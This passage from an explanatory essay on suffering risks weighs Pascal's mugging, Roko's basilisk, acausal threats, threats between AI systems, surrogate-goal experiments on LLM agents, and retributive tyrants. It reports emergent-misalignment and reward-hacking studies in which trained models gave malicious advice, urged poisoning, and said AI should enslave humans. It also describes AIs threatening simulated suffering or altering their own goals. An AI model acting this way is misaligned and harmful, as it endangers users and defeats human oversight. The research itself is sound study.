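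This rule could be abused if any collection of tiny risks counted. But a person who crosses the road every day takes a new chance each time, while everyone who fears the basilisk is worrying about the same single chance.

Experts can also estimate how often Lewis's examples happen, because engines have failed and asteroids have hit the Earth before. Nobody has a comparable record of s-risks. His argument shows that s-risks would deserve ordinary consideration if their probability were above one in a million, but it doesn't show that their probability is that high.

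### The effect of one person's work

The probability of a catastrophe is different from the probability that one person's effort will prevent it. Suppose an s-risk has a 1% chance of happening, and everyone working on it could together reduce this to 0.9%. Their work would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. In *S-risks*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) estimated that fewer than 50 people were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. If 50 people contributed equally, each would account for a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing it, which is within Lewis's range for an engine failure during a flight. A donor who paid for a thousandth of the work would account for a one in a million chance.

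If the disaster had a probability of only 10⁻¹², even preventing it entirely would reduce the risk by no more than 10⁻¹². A person can therefore reduce a risk by at most its full probability, and possibly by far less.

Lewis does not think an effort is Pascalian just because each person's contribution is tiny. A pilot who skips a training session will almost certainly never cause a crash, and a careful building inspector may never prevent a collapse. Training and inspections are still worthwhile because many such contributions add up to fewer disasters.

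For s-risks, it is unclear whether the contributions add up. The reduction from 1% to 0.9% was an assumption that nobody can check against a safety record. In his 2020 article, Baumann describes an argument much like the leverage penalty: the more people the future contains, the less each of them influences it, so larger stakes may not make present work more valuable. He replies that people alive now may be unusually influential, because they can affect later generations, who can't affect them.

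DiGiovanni explains that unpredictable events might also stop the good influence of present efforts from growing or turn it into a bad one. He suggests concentrating on conditions that would last for a very long time once established, such as the goals of a powerful AI, because one then has to predict only the events that lead up to them. Even those events are difficult to predict. He thinks work on making AI follow its designers' intentions could reduce some s-risks while increasing others, partly by giving malevolent people control of a powerful technology.

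Baumann admits there is a "fine line" between taking expected value seriously and falling for Pascalian reasoning. He favours a moderate rather than exclusive focus on the worst outcomes. That seems reasonable, because there is much better evidence about how mass suffering happens than about how to prevent it decades in advance.

### Published estimates

No agreed estimate of the probability of s-risks exists. In the LessWrong thread *How likely are s-risks*, someone asked for published figures, and the user who replied said there was no consensus and gave no number. Most researchers have offered only comparisons or general judgements:

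| Source | Date | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 2017 | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI |
| Baumann | 2020 | Hard to argue that the probability is tiny enough to outweigh the scale |
| Hilton | 2022 | Outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction |
| DiGiovanni | 2023 | The worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction |

The *Non-Negligible* essay says nobody can calculate a precise figure. Caviola and Saad give percentages, but for the creation of digital minds, not for an s-risk.

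Daniel and Hilton may be talking about different things when they appear to contradict each other. Under Daniel's definition, a future could be mostly happy and still contain an s-risk. Hilton thinks a very large future population might well experience more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth, simply because of its size. His low estimate applies only to futures so bad that extinction would be better. DiGiovanni likewise limits his comparison to the worst s-risks.

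There are also general reasons for optimism. Hilton notes that agents usually seek happiness and avoid suffering, and Baumann observes that many people try to do good while few deliberately try to do harm. Better technology may also make it easier for people to get what they want without hurting anyone. These reasons count most strongly against s-risks that require a sadist and less against those that arise from neglect. The people who built factory farms were also seeking happiness and avoiding suffering, but mostly for themselves.

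There is no agreed figure, but a sceptic might accept the survey's 73% chance that someone will eventually create digital minds. For neglect of them to become an s-risk, they must then become astronomically numerous, many must suffer severely, and nobody must prevent it. To bring the total below Lewis's threshold of one in a million, the sceptic would have to give these three steps an average probability of only about 1% each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. If she gave each of them 10%, the total would be about 1 in 1,400.

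A sceptic could defend the lower figures, especially for the astronomical numbers, which have no precedent. She could also reject the 73%, for example because she is convinced that computers can't be conscious. But she would be disagreeing about how technology will develop, what minds are and how people treat beings that can't complain, and there is evidence to discuss on each question.

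## Tests for telling Pascalian scenarios from serious ones

An argument is Pascalian if it recommends an act only because an enormous stake outweighs a tiny probability. People often use the word more loosely, for any argument with a large number in it. Yudkowsky complained about this in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), using the example of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Told that cryonics might give a person a thousand more years of life, a listener objects that this is Pascal's wager. The listener has noticed that so large a payoff would justify the cost even at a tiny probability, and then assumes without justification that the probability is tiny.

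*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* describes LessWrong readers making the same mistake when they called concern for insects a Pascal's mugging, although the argument allowed for a 10% probability that insects can feel. Concern for artificial minds invites the same reaction because there are so many possible victims.

A useful test must depend on something other than the size of the stake. It should also be applied to a particular act, because one scenario can lead to both sensible and foolish proposals. The four acts considered below are paying Pascal's mugger five dollars, donating out of fear of the basilisk, funding research on how to recognise suffering in AI systems, and cooperating with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

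| An argument looks Pascalian if... | Mugger | Basilisk | Artificial minds | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence:* no observation favours the story over its rivals | Very nearly | Yes, for the punishment | No | No |
| *Stake:* the teller can raise it faster than its probability falls | Yes | Only up to physical limits | No | No |
| *Direction:* equally good reasons support the opposite act | Very nearly | Yes | No | No |
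| *Size:* the act has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference | Yes | Almost certainly | Depends on who acts | No |
| *Learning:* no feasible observation would change the decision | Yes, for someone who would pay | Yes, until someone builds the AI | No | No |
| *Other grounds:* the act is worthless without the huge stake | Usually | Depends on the donor | No | No |
| *Causation:* the act affects the outcome only acausally | No | No | No | Yes |
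| *Response:* the danger would shrink if the target were sure to refuse | Probably | Yes | No | No |

### Tests that lower the probability

People can reasonably come to believe something that started out very improbable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky gives the example of tossing a coin 20 times and writing down the results. The chance of that exact sequence was 1 in 1,048,576, yet anyone who watched is sure it happened. The test is whether someone has observed anything that would be much more likely if the scenario were true than if it were false.

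One test is what evidence supports a scenario. In Pascal's mugging, the only evidence is the mugger's word. For Roko's basilisk, there is plenty of evidence that people are trying to build a superintelligence, but none that it would punish anyone over their past donations. The case for worrying about the suffering of artificial minds rests on how people treat farm animals and how easily software can be copied, though nobody knows whether computers can be conscious. When a program has to predict what its copy will do, someone can compare the two programs and their inputs.

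A committed expected-value maximiser should let this test lower her probability estimate, but she has no reason to ignore the probability that remains. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal puts the mugger's chance of delivering at 10⁻¹⁶, so he expects to gain 100 happy days. At 10⁻¹⁹, he would expect only a tenth of a day. His decision therefore depends on a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

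This doesn't get him out of paying, though. If he thinks 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰ are equally plausible, the average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the offer is still worth 50 days. The unreliability of his estimate justifies refusing only if he has reason to think the estimate is too high. He may well have such a reason, since the mugger chose the story for its effect on him.

The mugger can also choose the size of the stake. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". An engineer who warns that a dam could flood 1,000 homes has presumably counted them, and someone else can check the count. The mugger could just as easily have added another up-arrow to his number, so it doesn't indicate how many people are in danger.

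Claims about large numbers do carry some probability penalty. Yudkowsky considers a mugger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. Fully describing the mugger's world and motives might take more than 332 bits. Under the formal version of Occam's razor, the starting probability would then be less than one in a googol, and the expected benefit less than one life. This answer fails for a googolplex because, like the numbers Yudkowsky writes with arrows, a googolplex has a description too short to offset its size. Exaggerating the number of victims stops helping the mugger only if the listener's probability falls at least as fast as that number rises, as it does under the leverage penalty.

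Someone describing the basilisk can keep adding simulated victims until the AI would run out of matter and energy. Writers on artificial minds can exaggerate too, but their figures depend on claims about computers that other people can check. Research on AI suffering could also be worthwhile even if no more than a few billion such minds ever existed.

### Arguments that work equally well in reverse

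*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* proposes a "Reversal/Inconsistency Test", under which one should treat reasoning as a Pascal's mugging if it seems to support two incompatible acts equally well. Bostrom's mugger fails the test because there might equally be an "anti-mugger" who would reward Pascal for keeping his money.

Balfour's Pascal tries something similar. After the mugger warns him that driving to one shop might lead to a collision with a diplomat, Pascal invents a danger in going to the other. The shop near the diplomats has calming blue packaging, and its rival's is a fierce orange. Spending his money at the blue shop makes it more likely to stay open, so some future leader might shop there and avoid a rash decision that would have caused global instability. The mugger admires the story but denies that it exactly balances his own.

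As with rival basilisks, a maximiser will act on any difference that remains between the opposing scenarios, so the test is more useful for checking whether anyone has given a reason for the act that could not equally support its opposite. For example, research on AI suffering could backfire by giving developers false reassurance, but a reliable way of detecting pain would at least let a company try to avoid causing it without having to guess.

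Other proposals about artificial minds do less well. Suppose a law required developers to build AI systems that talk about their feelings. The law might reveal real suffering, or it might produce a great many convincing complaints from systems that feel nothing. Someone could take the danger seriously and still not know whether to support the law.

The copy case shows how evidence can settle the direction. An anti-copy would always make the opposite choice, so with the payoffs used earlier, someone facing one would get nothing by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. If she thought a copy and an anti-copy were equally likely, cooperating would be worth $500,000 on average and defecting $501,000, so she should defect. She has a reason to cooperate with an exact copy because she knows the two programs are identical, which rules out an anti-copy.

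### Thresholds and other reasons not to act

Another approach is to keep the probability estimate unchanged but refuse to act on it if it is too small. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a 2025 survey of possible thresholds, begins with the position of people who would set none. It states that "There are no Pascal’s muggings, only bad bets" for someone who simply maximises expected value.

People who want a threshold have to decide which probability it applies to. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that it should apply to the probability that one's own act makes the difference, not the probability of the catastrophe. Thornley thinks work on AI safety passes this test, because the people doing it are often close to those who make the important decisions. The same reasoning would favour a scientist who advises a large AI developer about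 machine suffering over a donor who adds $100 to a large fund.

The EA Forum topic page *Pascal's Mugging* points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Gregory Lewis's rule about dividing up risks deals with that problem, but not with Wilkinson's objection that people who reject fanaticism may have to give absurd weight to tiny differences in probability. Suppose two research projects could each save a billion people. One has a 1.01 in a million chance of success and the other a 0.99 in a million chance, so their expected benefits are 1,010 and 990 lives. With a threshold of one in a million, the first project is better than certainly saving 500 people, while the second is worse than certainly saving one. Nothing about the world justifies treating the projects so differently, and a committed maximiser will reject the threshold. Other people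 may accept this arbitrariness if it protects them from Pascal's muggings.

#### Whether evidence could change the decision

Investigating a serious risk usually produces findings that people can act on. For example, research might show that a certain kind of AI system can't feel anything, and developers could then stop worrying about it. Someone facing a supposed copy could find a difference between the two programs and defect if the chance of a match fell below 0.5005.

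Someone who pays the mugger because he threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would not change her mind if she found evidence against his story. Even if the evidence made it a trillion times less likely, the expected number of deaths would still be too large to write down. The basilisk, by contrast, is hard to investigate because nobody can examine an AI that doesn't exist and, by Roko's account, anyone who studies the threat more closely becomes a better target.

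A maximiser who might learn more about a danger has a reason to investigate before she spends much, but she won't ignore a danger merely because she can't learn more about it. A doctor who has to treat a patient before the test results arrive, for example, still has to weigh the possibilities. This test is therefore better for identifying what to study than for ruling anything out.

#### Whether the act is good anyway

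Research on AI suffering could help the first few sentient systems even if there were never enough such systems to create an s-risk. Some donations to AI safety are also worthwhile for reasons unrelated to punishment. In Yudkowsky's later version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger is poorly dressed, and giving five dollars to a poor man may be kind whether or not he has magic powers.

In such cases the huge stake has no effect on the decision. The same can be true when a threat forbids an act. In a variant called "Pascal's reverse-mugging", which appears alongside *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a stranger forbids Pascal to pick some apples worth $5 and threatens an unimaginable number of deaths if he does. If Pascal was going to pick them before he heard the threat, he should still pick them.

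A maximiser will count these ordinary benefits too. But if she puts no limit on the stakes, a few apples or a kind deed will hardly affect her total, so she can't accept this test as a reason to ignore the threat.

### Why acausality is not the dividing line

The acausal part of Roko's argument isn't necessarily what makes it Pascalian. The argument relies on the kind of reasoning that leads people to cooperate with their copies, and LessWrong's page on the basilisk includes a picture of an agent that does so.

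Pascal's mugger makes an entirely causal threat. He stands in front of his victim and tells her what he wants, and if his story is true, her answer will cause him to kill or spare people. Cooperating with an exact copy of oneself is acausal, but it doesn't involve a minute probability or an enormous stake. A causal decision theorist will still defect, but only because she thinks cooperating would cost her $1,000, not because she thinks the million is unlikely.

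The basilisk makes the distinction even less useful. The donor has a causal influence on the AI, since her donation might help create it and might lead it to spare her, but the AI has no causal influence on her. Neither direction of influence separates the Pascalian cases from the serious ones. The basilisk belongs with the mugger and research on AI suffering if we classify the cases by the donor's influence, and with the copy if we classify them by the AI's.

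An acausal argument can be Pascalian. Suppose a being in a distant galaxy could save 10⁴⁰ lives, and there is a 10⁻³⁰ chance that it will make the same choice as a person on Earth. By choosing well, the person saves 10 billion lives in expectation, but only because the number of lives at stake is large enough to outweigh the tiny probability. Pascal's mugging has the same weakness, though it involves no acausal link.

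Doubts about decision theory can still be a reason to discount an acausal benefit, usually by an ordinary amount. Suppose someone gives logical decision theory a 10% chance of being right and causal decision theory 90%, and weighs the two by their probabilities. Cooperating with her copy gains her $999,000 if the logical theory is right and costs her $1,000 if the causal theory is right. The weighted gain is $99,900 and the weighted loss is $900, so she should cooperate. Her doubts reduce the benefit by a factor of ten, which is trivial compared with the factors in a Pascal's mugging.

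### Two diagnoses of the basilisk

People who reject the basilisk tend to give two reasons without separating them. One is that the punishment is extremely unlikely. The other is that threats exist only because some people give in to them, so nobody has a reason to threaten a person who is sure to refuse.

A simple model shows how they differ. Suppose giving in costs *D* and the punishment costs *H*. The threatener has a chance *t* of threatening someone who would give in, and a chance *u* of threatening someone who would refuse. If she does refuse, it carries out the punishment with probability *f*. People who give in lose *tD* on average, and people who refuse lose *ufH*, so refusing is the better policy if

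*ufH* < *tD*.

In the table, *D* is 1, *H* is 1,000 and *t* is 10%:

| Situation | *u* | *f* | Average loss from giving in | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment is very unlikely | 10% | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Only people who give in receive threats | 0% | 100% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Threats are credible and reach everyone | 10% | 50% | 0.1 | 50 |

Refusing is better in both rows, in the first because the punishment almost never happens, and in the second even though the threatener always follows through. Mechanical blackmail resembles the second row. The harm is large but not astronomical, and it is certain once the program is running, yet Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse to pay. So a threat can be worth refusing even if it isn't Pascalian.

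The two diagnoses would lead to different decisions if the facts changed. Suppose a company built a superintelligence and published code showing that it would punish people who had not donated. The punishment would no longer be improbable, so anyone who had relied on the first diagnosis would have to reconsider. Someone who relied on the second could still refuse, as long as the AI punished only people it had expected to give in. If it punished everyone who had not donated, regardless of what it had expected, her case would belong in the third row.

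Schwarz and MacAskill cannot use the second diagnosis. Once a real threat has arrived, refusing can no longer prevent it, so they would compare only *fH* with *D*. Their reason for ignoring the basilisk must be that *f* is tiny or that no threat has arrived.

It also doesn't apply to every Pascalian argument. When Balfour's mugger leaves Pascal to worry about diplomats and shopping routes, nobody is trying to get anything out of him. He can't make a collision less likely by resolving not to care about it. If his worry is a mistake, there must be another reason, such as the poor evidence for it or the equally plausible story about the other shop.

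*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives an example of why strategy matters. An agent claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips across it unless an AI that values only paperclips hands over a few resources. Even a 10⁻¹² chance that the threat is credible might be enough to make the AI comply. The AI might therefore want to change its own goals so that such threats no longer influence it.

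That could protect paperclips from blackmailers, who would have less to gain by threatening them. It would not help against an asteroid heading for the paperclip factory, because the asteroid's path doesn't depend on the AI's goals. An agent that follows functional decision theory may not need to change its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an agent would not want to switch to causal decision theory even after receiving a blackmail letter, because it would expect the switch to attract more blackmail.

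### Refusing the mugger without rejecting fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, and when asked, he said he would accept Pascal's wager where the stakes are moral, with some minor provisos. But he thought someone who accepts fanaticism could probably avoid paying Pascal's mugger. The mugging requires another agent who acts strategically to get what he wants, and an expected-value maximiser might be able to refuse if her decision rule took more account of strategy. He called this speculation and had no concrete proposal.

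We can develop the idea by treating a mugger's approach as evidence about whether he is a genuine wizard. Suppose a genuine wizard would approach anybody, while an impostor would approach someone who always pays half the time and someone who always refuses only one time in 1,000, perhaps for a bet. Any given wizard is then 1,000 times as likely as any given impostor to approach the refuser, but only twice as likely to approach the payer. Becoming known as someone who pays therefore makes the mugger's request 500 times weaker as evidence that he is a wizard.

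A factor of 500 makes little difference against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. The inequality above has the same limitation, because if *H* is that large, the slightest chance that someone would threaten a known refuser makes refusing look disastrous. But the model leaves out the chance that a habit of paying would attract genuine wizards who would otherwise have left everyone alone and might kill their hostages anyway. Nobody knows which danger is greater. Wilkinson's suggestion therefore shows that a defender of fanaticism need not assume paying has the higher expected value, but it doesn't prove that refusing does.

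The basilisk is easier to refuse because its stake is smaller. Suppose the punishment would be a billion times as bad as giving in. If the AI were certain to follow through, refusing would be the better policy only if refusers were less than a billionth as likely to be threatened as people who give in. If the chance of follow-through were one in a million, that threshold would rise to a thousandth. The two diagnoses support each other, so each can be weaker than it would need to be alone.

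## Borderline cases: threats between AI systems, retributive rule and distant superintelligences

Roko's argument fails mainly because a future AI would gain nothing by punishing people for old donations, and because nobody today could tell whether it was bluffing. Other scenarios also involve deliberate punishment, perhaps of simulated minds, but don't have those weaknesses. Two AI systems in contact can state their demands and inspect each other's computers. A ruler who thinks wrongdoers deserve endless pain gets what he wants by inflicting it. Distant superintelligences might understand each other far better than a human could understand either.

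### Threats between AI systems in contact

Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over a resource, and one of them cares about human and animal welfare. The other could demand a larger share and threaten to create a billion suffering simulated minds if refused. Even a system that doesn't enjoy causing suffering could choose this threat because its rival cares about suffering, much as a kidnapper takes a child because her parents love her.

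An AI that threatens another AI has no need to hurt anyone if its target gives in. The danger is that bargaining breaks down and the AI carries out its threat. Unlike the basilisk, it may have a reason to follow through. It might have committed itself in advance, or it might want its next demand to be credible, since AIs in contact can deal with each other many times.

Bargaining can break down even between intelligent AIs that bear each other no malice. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each takes some time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. If both do, their demands total 120% and cannot both be met. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but then the other would have had a reason to demand more.

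The evidence for this chain of causes is much better than the evidence for Roko's. People have threatened each other throughout history, and some wars have started because each side expected the other to back down. The target would also receive an actual threat, and could check whether the threatener had the computing power to carry it out.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that an AI would choose to threaten simulated minds. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* points out that conventional threats may require fewer resources and be more effective. An attack on a city or a power grid would be terrible, but it would not be an s-risk.

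### Making a threat harmless

An AI could adopt a policy of refusing all threats, but that won't stop a threatener that has already committed to punishing refusal. A surrogate goal is meant to limit the damage in such cases. It is an extra goal that someone gives an AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of anything that person values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies s-risks, and Baumann named it a year later.

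Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals with a business dispute. A rival tells a business owner's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. The owner has told his agent to care as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same but do him no harm.

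Suppose that leaving the market would cost the owner $200 and gain the rival $200, and that the advertisements would do him $500 of damage:

| Outcome | Rival | Owner, if she threatens advertisements | Owner, if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | +$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| The agent refuses and she follows through | −$100 | −$500 | $0 |
| Average, if the agent gives in 60% of the time | +$80 | −$320 | −$120 |

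The rival averages $80 either way, so she loses nothing by switching, while the owner is $200 better off. To give her a reason to switch, the agent could treat $99 of burned money like $100 of advertisements. Her average gain would then rise by 40 cents.

Adopting a surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be. If the threat was to torture simulated minds, the target's surrogate goal might be to stop the threatener from using the same computing power to calculate digits of π. If negotiation then failed, the threatener would calculate those digits instead of carrying out the torture, which would cause no extra suffering.

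The scheme works only if the agent is as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to the harmful one, and the rival believes this. An agent that knows the burned money will hurt nobody will be tempted to refuse. If it refuses the harmless threat more often, the rival will go back to threatening to run advertisements.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared four methods:

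- **Instructions:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- **Training:** they trained the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would have answered the ordinary threat.
- **Three prompts:** the model identified a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the new version in a separate session that contained no mention of surrogate goals.
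- **Three prompts with training:** they also trained a model specially for the rewriting.

Training and a three-prompt method worked about equally well, and both did far better than instructions alone. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, while the other methods sometimes changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. This matters because an agent that routinely stopped people from burning money would be disruptive.

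The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and the models could only give in or refuse. The results show that people can build the required behaviour into an AI for simple written scenarios, but not that a rival AI would trust it or that it would persist in a much more capable system.

Besides adopting surrogate goals, AIs could make a safe Pareto improvement by agreeing to simulate a war and honour the result, provided the simulation left out anyone who could suffer. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if they clashed, each would try to take over without using the device, which would make the conflict less destructive.

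DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt such arrangements without human help, but sees several ways they might not. If conflict becomes less damaging, agents may demand more, just as insured people may take more risks. Different agents may also insist on different improvements. And developers could rule out a surrogate goal by accident. For example, an AI forbidden to change its values without human approval could not adopt one if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change.

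Research on these arrangements does well on most of the tests for Pascalian reasoning. Experiments can change researchers' minds, and AIs that avoid wasteful conflict would be useful even if no s-risk was ever likely. Like the basilisk's threat, these threats exist partly because targets might give in, but here the target's designers can change how it responds before any threat arrives. Size is the least certain test, because there is no agreed estimate of how likely such a conflict is or how much one researcher could reduce the risk.

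### Whether AI systems could become malicious

A surrogate goal won't satisfy a threatener that actually wants to hurt its rival. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, defines spite as a preference for frustrating what other agents want, and vengefulness as spite towards those an agent believes have wronged it. Punitiveness is a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately, and sadism is a desire for suffering itself.

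Any of these traits could make an AI more willing to carry out a threat. In the inequality used for the basilisk, they lower *c*, the value the punisher loses by following through. A punisher that wants the suffering enough has a negative *c* and will follow through even if this influences nobody.

An AI might acquire such a trait by accident. In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains, the others lose. An AI trained on many such games might come to value other players' losses for their own sake, and then act spitefully in situations where everyone could gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk investigated this possibility in 2025, but had not published the results when it reviewed the year's work. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a related test of envy, in which some language models gave up their own gains to reduce another model's advantage.

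The Center on Long-Term Risk used to concentrate on suffering caused by conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* now also considers AIs that might want to cause suffering for other reasons. The Center's researchers study "personas", bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training a model to show one trait may bring out the others.

Several experiments summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list support this idea. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe training models to write insecure code. They explain in an earlier report that the models did this without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In the worst cases, up to 50% of their answers were misaligned.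 The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples wanted the insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

According to Nature Asia, the researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that kind of behaviour in others, though they don't know how it spreads. The training examples don't have to be harmful. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average after training on unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

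In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on tasks such as writing poems and coding simple functions. After this training, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a partial remedy in *Inoculation Prompting*. They told the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then removed the instruction afterwards. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish later answered in capitals, but in English. The same method reduced the malicious behaviour caused by narrow training.

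These experiments show that training can produce hostile behaviour that nobody intended, which makes an accidentally malicious AI more plausible. But a model can write something cruel without having a goal of making anyone suffer, and the misaligned models behaved inconsistently. The 50% figure is a share of test answers, so it is very weak evidence about the probability of an s-risk. That would also require an AI with lasting malice and enormous power that nobody could stop. Taylor is unsure whether results from current models will apply to much more capable ones, because researchers can't recreate the high-stakes conflicts they worry about.

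Reducing spite could also backfire. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) think it is moderately more likely to help than to harm, but warn that hostile AIs might offer worse deals to an AI that seemed less spiteful. Taylor asks whether, conversely, training a model to resist exploitation would make it more punitive.

### Rulers who want endless punishment

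People can also want suffering for its own sake. Retributivists think it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Most people have some retributive feelings, but they usually want limited punishments for a small number of serious offenders. Researchers who study ideological fanaticism worry about people who would remove the limits on both the punishment and the number of people punished. Ideological fanaticism combines absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means against it, and is unrelated to expected value.

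Such people could cause an s-risk in five steps:

1. A leader or movement decides that a large group of people deserves extreme, permanent suffering.
2. The leader or movement seizes power, perhaps with the help of AI.
3. Automated surveillance and weapons make the new regime impossible to overthrow.
4. The regime acquires the technology to keep enormous numbers of minds in agony, perhaps in simulations.
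5. It uses the technology, and nobody outside intervenes.

There is good historical evidence for the first two steps. According to the same researchers, fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800. Those ten account for 68% of the deaths in the 116 episodes that each killed more than 100,000 people. The Nazis, Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge all ran systems of torture that often inflicted more pain than was needed to intimidate people or extract information.

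The third step has only partial precedents. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the North Korean regime has lasted since 1948. AI could let a regime watch everyone and fight without loyal soldiers, and a ruler who could extend his life indefinitely would avoid the problem of succession. The last two steps have never happened on anything like the necessary scale.

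The researchers are not historians, and they admit that many of their classifications are debatable. They leave out accidental famines, and most of the deaths in the Atlantic and Arab slave trades happened before their starting date. One critic argues that unequal power matters more than ideology, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism. One of the researchers replies that the United States was overwhelmingly dominant from about 1990 to 2015, a relatively peaceful period.

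The disagreement matters because the critic would spread power more widely, while the researchers care more about the values of whoever holds it. For an s-risk of this kind, values seem more important, because a conqueror who only wants land has no reason to torture people forever. Spreading power would protect the world from a single tyrant, but it might leave a fanatical regime in control of its own territory. Even a territory covering 1% of the reachable universe could contain an astronomical number of victims.

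The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common extreme retributive views are. They counted respondents only if they said in separate questions that they wanted someone to create a hell, that the punishment should last for ever, and that at least 1% of people deserved it.

| Country group | Consistently wanted a hell | Would consistently create such a system |
|---|---|---|
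| United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | 11–14% | 7–11% |
| China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | 19–25% | 16–23% |

These figures are alarming, but they come from only 1,084 people, because the researchers excluded nearly two-thirds of the respondents. Many participants contradicted themselves, translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and people often answer online surveys without thinking. Even those who meant their answers might never act on them. Support for creating a hell was only modestly correlated with sadism (0.25) and several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

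Religion does not fully explain the results either, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Christian and Muslim teaching generally reserves the judgement of souls for God, so most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemous. The researchers imagine a fanatic who builds one to make his scripture come true, or an AI that creates the afterlife its user expects because it is too eager to please. Both scenarios are much more speculative than the danger of a cruel dictatorship.

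A ruler might also inflict vast suffering without any ideology. *What is malevolence* discusses sadism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which tend to occur together and vary by degree. People with these traits can be difficult to recognise, partly because they may also have moral convictions. Spite seems to belong to the same cluster. In a sample of 1,261 people, Moshagen and colleagues (2018) found that spite correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with sadism. It isn't clear that the traits would cluster the same way in an AI.

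There are reasons to expect fanatics to lose. The researchers count Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the only authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together these have about 2% of the world's population and produce 0.5% of its output. Fanatical regimes also tend to ignore inconvenient evidence and drive away talented people, as Nazi Germany did with its Jewish scientists. But these disadvantages take time to matter, and a regime that controlled a superintelligence might not need to stay competitive.

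The standard reply to the basilisk, that punishment would achieve nothing, does not work against a retributive ruler, because he wants punishment for its own sake. His victims also cannot protect themselves by resolving never to give in. He might even make Roko's threat openly, by announcing that he will punish everyone who fails to support him. A selfish person might then have a reason to obey, but an altruist would also have to consider how much her support would help him gain power over everyone else.

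Preventing retributive tyrants from gaining power easily passes most of the tests. It works through ordinary cause and effect, there is evidence about which institutions restrain tyrants, and it is worthwhile even if no tyrant could cause an s-risk. Work on this danger might backfire by spreading the idea of artificial hells, though the idea of hell is already familiar. The main uncertainty is whether anyone would have the power, the technology and the desire to torture people on an astronomical scale.

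### Threats between distant superintelligences

Wei Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that AIs probably can't extort humans acausally. He is more worried about what will happen after someone builds advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values. The argument for ignoring the basilisk relies on the limits of human minds, and those limits would no longer apply.

In one hypothetical case, two superintelligences are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One adopts a policy of torturing simulated minds unless distant AIs promote its goals. The other cares about suffering, works out that such a policy probably exists, and gives in. Giving in might mean wasting a whole civilisation's resources or hurting its people.

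A threat between two superintelligences resembles the story of Alice and Bob, but with much more capable minds. A human can't distinguish an AI that would punish her from one that is bluffing, so *d*, the difference that real follow-through makes to her behaviour, is close to zero. A superintelligence might be able to tell them apart. If it would certainly obey a punisher and ignore a bluffer, *d* would be 1, and the punisher's threat would always work, so it would never have to torture anyone.

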